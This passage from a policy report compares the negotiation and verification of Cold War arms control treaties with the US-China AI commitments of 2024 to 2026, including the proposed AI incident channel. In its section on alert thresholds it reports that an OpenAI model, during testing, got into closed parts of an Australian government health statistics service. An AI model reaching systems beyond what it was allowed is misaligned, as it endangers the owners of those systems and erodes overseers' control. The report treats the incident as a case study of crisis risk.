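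| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 to April 1972 (2 years 9 months) | All biological weapons | None | In force, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| SALT I, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 to May 1972 (2 years 6 months) | Missile defences, launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means | The US left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
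| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 (6 years) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection until 2001, national technical means | Ended in 2019 |
| Presidential initiatives | 27 September to 5 October 1991 (8 days) | Mostly short-range nuclear weapons | None | Never formally ended |
| New START | May 2009 to April 2010 (11 months) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | On-site inspection, national technical means | Expired in February 2026 |

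### A ban on bombs in orbit

Early in 1957, the United States proposed international checks on the testing of objects sent into space. The Soviet Union refused. It was then testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union for years would not discuss weapons in space unless the United States also closed the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments thought closing the bases would upset the military balance.

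The Soviet Union dropped the condition after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. On 19 September 1963 Gromyko told the UN that his government wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the American ambassador replied that the United States had no intention of putting any there. A month later the General Assembly unanimously called on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution included no way to verify compliance, but American officials supported it because they thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

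The treaty mostly turned this political commitment into law. Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, wrote that progress began on 7 May 1966, when he asked his UN ambassador to begin consultations. Both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope. By September the negotiators had settled most of the text. They spent the autumn on smaller matters, such as who could visit a base on the Moon. Governments signed the treaty on 27 January 1967.

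Neither side had to dismantle anything, and bombs in orbit weren't very attractive weapons. A bomb in a low orbit passes over a given city only now and then and is hard to repair, while a missile in an underground silo can reach the same city in about half an hour. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, although they travel through space. The Soviet Union was also testing a missile that would come down before completing an orbit, and the United States decided that this did not break the treaty.

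The 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives each party the right to visit the others' stations on the Moon, though there were none to inspect when it was signed. It gives no right to inspect a satellite before launch. Tracking stations can show that an object is in orbit but not necessarily what is inside it. This became a practical problem in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit and use against satellites. Russia denied it, and the treaty provided no way to check the claim.

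It's easier for governments to ban a weapon before anybody has it, but in this case it also helped that nobody wanted it very much. Superintelligence would meet at most the first condition.

### Giving up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. American officials thought these weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that biological weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States.

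Diplomats had been trying to ban biological and chemical weapons together since the 1920s. After poison gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*. Countries could still make and store them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a dispute over whether to keep the two linked long delayed a stronger ban. Chemical weapons were harder to ban because armies had used gas on a huge scale and many still valued it, so linking the two made it harder to agree on a biological weapons ban.

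Britain separated biological from chemical weapons in a draft convention in July 1969. Nixon (1969) supported the draft's aims in his speech renouncing American biological weapons, though he wanted clearer wording to ensure "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban until March 1971, when it proposed its own draft covering only biological weapons. Five months later the superpowers submitted identical texts, and on 10 April 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

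The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The United States could accept this because it had already decided to give up the weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be no worse off than without a convention, apart from any false confidence the convention gave it.

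The Soviet Union did cheat. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to develop biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

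The lack of inspections also meant that the United States could not show that it had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed that the Americans had a secret programme like his own until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Inspections might have made it harder for Soviet officials to justify their programme to themselves, though they would probably not have been enough to stop it.

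Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that the convention has 189 members and still no independent inspectorate. It has formally lasted more than 50 years, but if an agreement lasts only until a major party stops complying, this one never really took effect.

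### Counting missiles from space

The superpowers relied far more on their long-range missiles than on biological weapons. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* begins its history of the talks with an American proposal in January 1964 to explore a freeze on these missiles. The United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved its lead. Nothing came of the proposal.

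By 1966 the Soviet Union was also building defences around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. In September 1967 the United States announced a limited system of its own, mainly against China. Such defences can make an arms race worse, because a country whose missiles may not get through has a reason to build more.

President Johnson announced on 1 July 1968, at the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks didn't open until 17 November 1969. The Americans used part of the delay to prepare. Records published by the U.S. Department of State cover nine months of this work, including the first meetings of a Verification Panel that studied what the United States could monitor.

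By then the two sides were close to parity, though with different strengths. During the talks, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles to about 1,500, while the United States stayed at 1,054. But the United States had more bombers and was starting to put several warheads on each missile.

This made it hard to agree on what to count. The Soviets wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have covered American bombers based in Europe but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at western Europe. When this failed, they proposed limiting only missile defences, but the Americans refused. The leaders broke the deadlock in May 1971 by agreeing to write a permanent treaty on defences and a temporary limit on offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

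The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Interim Agreement, which the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* classes as an executive agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The Americans could accept fewer launchers because they were ahead in warheads and bombers.

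Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country would use "national technical means of verification", a phrase that a declassified RAND report explains as "chiefly reconnaissance satellites of various kinds". American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960 and dropping the film back to Earth in capsules. CORONA satellites covered large areas and found the sites, and from 1963 GAMBIT satellites took detailed pictures of some of them. By 1968 analysts were sure enough of their coverage to state that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the treaty. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* covers this history using declassified documents.

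Both countries built the satellites to spy, and the treaty gave this spying a sort of legal protection. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means, which included spy satellites, or deliberately hiding things from them. Twelve years earlier, the shooting down of an American spy plane had wrecked a summit.

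The vague phrase also solved a secrecy problem. The US government wanted to reassure Congress that it could detect cheating, but until 1978 it didn't publicly admit that it photographed other countries from orbit. In 1969 NASA had proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite for checking treaties, but the government preferred to keep using secret satellites and refer to them by a euphemism.

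Satellite photographs could show how many silos a country had, because silos are large and take a long time to build, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. The Americans considered a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, pointed out that such a missile releases several objects in space, as did a satellite that returned its film in several capsules. The office tried and failed to define a ban that would stop the missiles without affecting the satellites. Another obstacle was that many American officials wanted to keep their country's lead in multiple warheads.

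Leaving out multiple-warhead missiles badly weakened the freeze. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each and have 3,000 without building any new launchers. Both countries added thousands of warheads this way during the 1970s.

The Americans were also at some risk of expecting too much from their satellites. During the talks, an officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that its representative needed to "temper the optimism" of the negotiators. In the most demanding case the office studied, monitoring would have required six launches a year, instead of four, of each of its two main types of photographic satellite. A 1969 budget cut had nearly ended the planned HEXAGON satellite, which would photograph large areas in much more detail than CORONA. HEXAGON survived partly because a CIA official showed that the American negotiating proposals depended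 on its pictures.

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries could raise suspicions, explain ambiguous activities and discuss amendments. A critic found no such body in *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the commission could not impose an answer. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty survived the dispute, but the Soviet foreign minister did not admit the violation until 1989, six years after the satellites found the radar.

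The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave formal notice in December 2001 and the United States left six months later, as the treaty allowed. For most of those 30 years, neither country knew how to build a defence worth the money. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. American leaders stopped accepting the restriction once they thought a limited defence might work and was worth having.

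### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites are less useful for monitoring missiles on trucks, which can drive into a forest or a shed. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary.

Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan had just offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. The American missiles hadn't arrived yet, so he was asking the Soviets to trade existing weapons for planned ones. Some of his officials reportedly liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a private compromise during a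 walk in the Jura mountains, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month that Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and was much less attached to secrecy than earlier Soviet leaders. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of large military exercises in Europe. At first Gorbachev refused a deal on intermediate-range missiles without limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, and this was one reason the Reykjavik summit that October ended without an agreement. On 28 February 1987 he dropped the condition, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December.

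The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or not. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The final terms were close to Reagan's 1981 offer, which had looked like propaganda at the time. The Soviet government had changed its mind about what it needed, and it accepted terms that required it to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

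The inspections went far beyond anything the superpowers had allowed each other before. Each gave the other detailed lists of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited to check the lists. They watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice to check for new ones. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The factory made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage very similar to the SS-20's, so the inspectors measured what came out and could X-ray some of it. Soviet inspectors did the same job outside a factory in Utah.

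Banning the missiles completely made the inspectors' work easier, because finding even one would prove cheating, while finding one under a limit of 100 would prove very little. The consultants behind the Baruch Plan had made a similar argument about uranium mines in 1946.

The United States had demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious site. When the Soviets began to accept intrusive inspection, American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American weapons factories and intelligence facilities, and in August 1987 the United States reduced its demands. During the earlier Baruch Plan and test ban talks, Washington hadn't had to decide how many foreign inspectors it would admit, because the Soviets had refused its terms.

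The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of other violations. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile, while American officials also complained that the treaty did nothing to limit China. The end of inspections doesn't necessarily explain the cheating, since the company that designed the missile was based in Yekaterinburg and the permanent inspectors had been watching a different factory.

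### Cuts without a treaty

In August 1991 hard-line officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They failed, but the Soviet Union was clearly breaking up, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers worried about who would end up with them.

START I, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed on 31 July, had taken nine years to negotiate. The Americans didn't have that long, so they prepared a set of cuts in about three weeks, which Bush announced on television on 27 September. The United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships, and end the constant alert of its bombers. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with cuts that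 matched most of these and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

These were political commitments, and each country would decide for itself how to keep them. The initiatives still removed thousands of weapons from service, far more than many treaties have. By the summer of 1992, Russia had brought back all the short-range nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, before anyone could have signed a treaty negotiated at the usual speed.

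Bush could move first because he was giving up weapons the United States no longer wanted. The shortest-range American missiles in West Germany had been meant to stop a Soviet invasion by exploding on German soil, and after German unification they had no sensible targets. The Americans would have been fairly content with these cuts even if Gorbachev had done nothing.

Nobody outside the Russian government can say exactly how many weapons it destroyed, moved or kept. American officials have accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, and Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States. Weapons as small as artillery shells would have been very hard to inspect, and an argument about how to count them could have prevented the cuts.

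### New START and the work it inherited

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and it expired in December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed in April 2009 to replace it. Negotiators began in May, and the presidents signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, about 11 months later.

New START's negotiators could be quick because START I's negotiators had already done most of the tedious work. They had spent years deciding when a missile counts as deployed, how to exchange lists of weapons, and what an inspector may measure. American and Russian inspectors had followed those rules for 15 years. New START simplified the procedures and improved some of them. START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START let inspectors check the number actually on a particular missile.

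New START took almost 28 years if the count starts in June 1982, when talks on START I opened. Its negotiators still missed their deadline, finishing four months after START I expired. Inspections stopped for 14 months because the new treaty didn't enter into force until February 2011.

New START required only modest reductions. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, but counted each bomber as one warhead even though a bomber can carry many more. Even so, Obama had to promise to spend heavily on nuclear weapons to get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 71 votes to 26. Kennedy had won support for the test ban in much the same way.

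The treaty ran for ten years, and the two countries used its single permitted extension to add five more. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, 12 years into the treaty and a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### What has replaced New START

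Nothing has replaced New START, so for the first time in decades no agreement limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Plan A expects any AI deal to end too, partly because the START treaties did.

Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked on a successor. President Trump turned this down, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China. An informal substitute seemed to exist for a short time. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

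When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant found no dialogue. The title of its article, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), refers to Washington's wish for a better agreement that would include China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would need long, meticulous work by experts (quoted in DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

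China is still unwilling to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. It argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the other two each had around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. Equal limits would either let China build up or require the others to make huge cuts, and unequal limits would formally commit China to a smaller arsenal. The Soviet Union faced the same choice in 1964, when it was behind the United States. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (May 2026) reported that China had already refused to discuss the size of its arsenal. China had also broken off talks on nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

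Trump said he got "a very positive response" when he raised denuclearization with Xi in Beijing that month, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) also reports that an American official claimed to have given Russia and China detailed proposals on openness, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

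On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In its two sentences on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

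Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The three governments had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, together with Britain and France, and had gone further that time by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. The five have regularly discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without any concrete result on arms control. Still, all three leaders had never met on the subject before, and some of the agreements that took years to negotiate began with vaguer promises.

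A successor to New START will probably be harder to write than New START was. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's bases in 2020, and the people who know the procedures are retiring or moving to other work. China has never taken part in inspections of this kind, so a treaty among all three countries would have to settle with China much of what the other two settled in the 1980s. An arrangement between Washington and Moscow alone could still reuse the old rules, which is a good argument for negotiating it first.

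### What the fast agreements had in common

The quick agreements all required little sacrifice from at least one of the governments that made them. The Outer Space Treaty banned something neither superpower was doing. Nixon and Bush each gave up weapons the United States no longer wanted, before any other country had promised anything. New START made small cuts under existing rules.

Governments also saved time by leaving out inspections or by using a system they already had. Without inspections, nobody could look inside a suspicious satellite, count Russia's nuclear artillery shells or find Biopreparat. The damage varied greatly. The 1991 initiatives did a lot of good even if Russia kept only some of its promises, because every weapon it destroyed made the world a little safer. The Biological Weapons Convention failed badly in the Soviet Union, where the programme it banned grew for more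 than 15 years.

The last stage of the INF talks is the best example of speed combined with strict checking. Only nine months passed between Gorbachev's concession in February 1987 and the signing of a treaty with the most intrusive inspections yet. But negotiators had already been working on the subject for more than five years, and the quick finish also depended on a Soviet leader who was prepared to reverse his country's policy on secrecy and accept unequal cuts. American diplomats could only keep an offer ready in case such a leader came to power.

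SALT I dealt with weapons that both sides still wanted and expected to keep improving. The talks took two and a half years, after almost six years of trying to start them, and the agreement did not cover warheads. None of the six agreements got a great power to give up a weapon it still valued, under strict inspection, less than a year after talks began.

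## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have made a handful of political commitments to each other about AI. These commitments don't limit the AI systems either country may build or include inspections or any other agreed form of checking.

After a meeting, the United States and China have usually published separate accounts, called readouts, rather than a joint text. Each government chooses what to include in its own. A government can easily disown words it never published, so a promise in both readouts is more reliable than one in a single readout or interview.

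| Promise | Date | Who announced it | Could a rival detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments | No |
| A protocol to keep powerful AI models from terrorists and criminals | May 2026 | The US Treasury Secretary, on television | Unclear without a text |
| A regular dialogue on AI | September 2026 | Both governments | Yes, if the meetings stop |
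| A channel for reporting AI incidents | September 2026 | Both governments | Only by discovering an unreported incident |
| Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | The US Treasury Secretary, on television | No |

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead the governance of AI. The talks produced no commitments, and the two sides held no second round while Biden was in office.

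In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence, although China had broken off talks on nuclear risks four months earlier.

This promise is the narrowest and the best documented. It was also easy to make, because the United States had adopted much the same rule in 2022 and few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's compliance, because the procedures for launching nuclear weapons are among its most closely guarded secrets. The promise also does not cover AI that only gives advice, so a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning could get both the warning and the recommended response from an AI system and still formally be in control.

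### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to visit since 2017. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. They planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such a protocol would be aimed at third parties, and it would not restrain either government.

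The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, though it covers details such as poultry imports. This omission casts doubt on some websites' reports that the two leaders signed an AI pact in Beijing.

Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he called it "of utmost importance" to keep that lead. His explanation matches *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which China wants a deal because it is losing. But his goal of keeping the lead is a problem for any larger agreement, since China would hardly want a deal that kept it behind.

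Specialists disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, was more guarded. Its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

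### A dialogue that began in the trade talks

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a dialogue on AI and a system for the two countries to warn each other about incidents that threatened national security. China said very little at first, according to *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Trump had not yet approved the idea, Lawrence and Nitzberg reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (2026). Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

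Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and the incident channel. China published its own list the next day.

The White House and Chinese versions are nearly identical, so the negotiators probably agreed on the wording together. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government promises a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Xi agreed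 to the name, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel together as its seventh item, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

In 2024 officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the AI talks. In 2026 the Treasury Secretary led it, alongside his work on tariffs. The change has some advantages, because the trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention. But a trade quarrel could now interrupt the AI talks, much as American arms sales to Taiwan led China to break off nuclear talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

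Trump showed no wish to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts his repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's insistence on human control. However, Xi's position requires little of him as long as nobody proposes a specific limit on Chinese AI.

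### What would set off an alert

The governments have announced the incident channel without explaining how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not name the channel's staff or say what should happen after an alert.

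In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of OpenAI's models got into parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

If the computers had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion by an American company and might well have suspected espionage. A quick explanation from the US government could have calmed them, but only if OpenAI had noticed the problem and told US officials, those officials had judged it serious enough to report, and somebody in Beijing had answered and believed the message. EconoTimes, citing the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Christopher LaRoche worries about such cases, in which one government mistakes a technical failure for an attack.

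The hardest part may be believing what the other government reports. A government that had carried out a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. An honest government might also hesitate to report a real accident, because the report would reveal what its companies' models can do and that one of those companies had lost control of a model.

The threshold is also hard to set. If it is low, officials will receive so many trivial alerts that they may stop paying attention, but a high one may leave them arguing about whether an incident qualifies during the most important hours.

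Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. The presidents agreed on a secure telephone link in 1997, and the armed forces have had a hotline since 2008. The military line gives each side 48 hours to respond, which would be very slow for a spreading computer attack, and American officials have complained that China sometimes doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon in 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026 the two militaries promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

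Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?* (2026) considers a different model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. These centres work around the clock and pass on routine notices, such as those that arms treaties require before missile launches. People who exchange messages every week are more likely to answer in a crisis. No treaty requires routine messages over the AI channel, so Washington and Beijing would have to find other reasons to use it regularly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

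### Voluntary promises at home

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

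China is not part of the accord, which creates no legal duty. The accord could still matter to the incident channel, because private companies run the leading American models and the government can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard of. Safety teams and auditors should make it somewhat more likely that someone notices an accident. Kokotajlo has argued that China would more readily join a scheme that America already runs at home, but a voluntary scheme is a rather weak example for American negotiators to cite.

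### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. These export controls are the most serious constraint either country has placed on the other's AI, but they are not arms control, because China never agreed to them.

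The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

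These are quite different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile defence system firing at an incoming rocket, where waiting for a person may take too long. The last would cover little more than the decision to start a battle, and would let machines fight most of it.

The Chinese account doesn't make clear which rule Xi accepted, if any. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to develop the overall relationship. It doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have said privately what Bessent reported, but China has made no public promise that others could hold it to.

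In 2024 the two governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement sounds much broader, but the evidence for it is weaker. It would also be very hard to verify, because a human-controlled drone can look exactly like an autonomous one, and a software update could make it autonomous overnight. The word "involved" is also weak, since an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision.

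Before the trip, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A session of the dialogue was due that month, but neither Reuters' report of his interview nor the Chinese account mentions one. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### How close this comes to the 1963 hotline

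The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963. Neither required inspections or parity. The hotline agreement came eight months after the end of the Cuban missile crisis. The governments announced the AI channel within a week of Bessent's proposal in New York, but two years and four months after the Geneva talks.

The hotline agreement was much more specific than the public text on the AI channel. Its annex set out the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit, and the equipment at each end. The line was working ten weeks later. The AI agreement is so far closer to a promise to build a hotline. Its public text on the channel is one sentence long, and more than seven weeks after the Washington summit nobody had said who would staff it.

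The hotline also followed a crisis that had shown both governments exactly why they needed it. American officials have explained the AI channel in more general terms. Bessent spoke of "common threats" and the need for openness between the two leading AI powers, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of "avoiding shared risks", but neither cited a particular incident. Public alarm in the United States may have had some influence, since the proposal came in the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models.

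There may have been a military scare as well. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), published three days after Xi's visit, describes a doomsday scenario that "flared up between nuclear powers" while the technology industry was focused on imaginary ones. If AI did bring the two countries close to war, it would be the nearest real counterpart to the false alarm in *Peace Through Prophecy*. But Bessent and Kratsios did not cite it as a reason for the channel, and governments can't learn what kind of warning they need from a scare they don't discuss with each other.

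## What conditions preceded the agreements

Knowing what made earlier agreements possible would help governments that want to turn the AI commitments of 2024 to 2026 into real limits. Seven conditions recur: parity, checks both sides could accept, a scope narrowed to what those checks could cover, earlier, smaller agreements, experts and institutions already at work, approval at home, and a crisis.

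The table applies these conditions to all the cases and adds three proposals that failed. A crisis counts if it came within about two years before the agreement or the failed talks. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Parity | Acceptable checks | Scope cut to fit checks | Earlier agreements | Experts and institutions | Approval at home | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
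| **Proposals that failed** | | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Never tested | Yes |
| Full test ban, 1958–63 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Never tested | Yes |
| **Agreements** | | | | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
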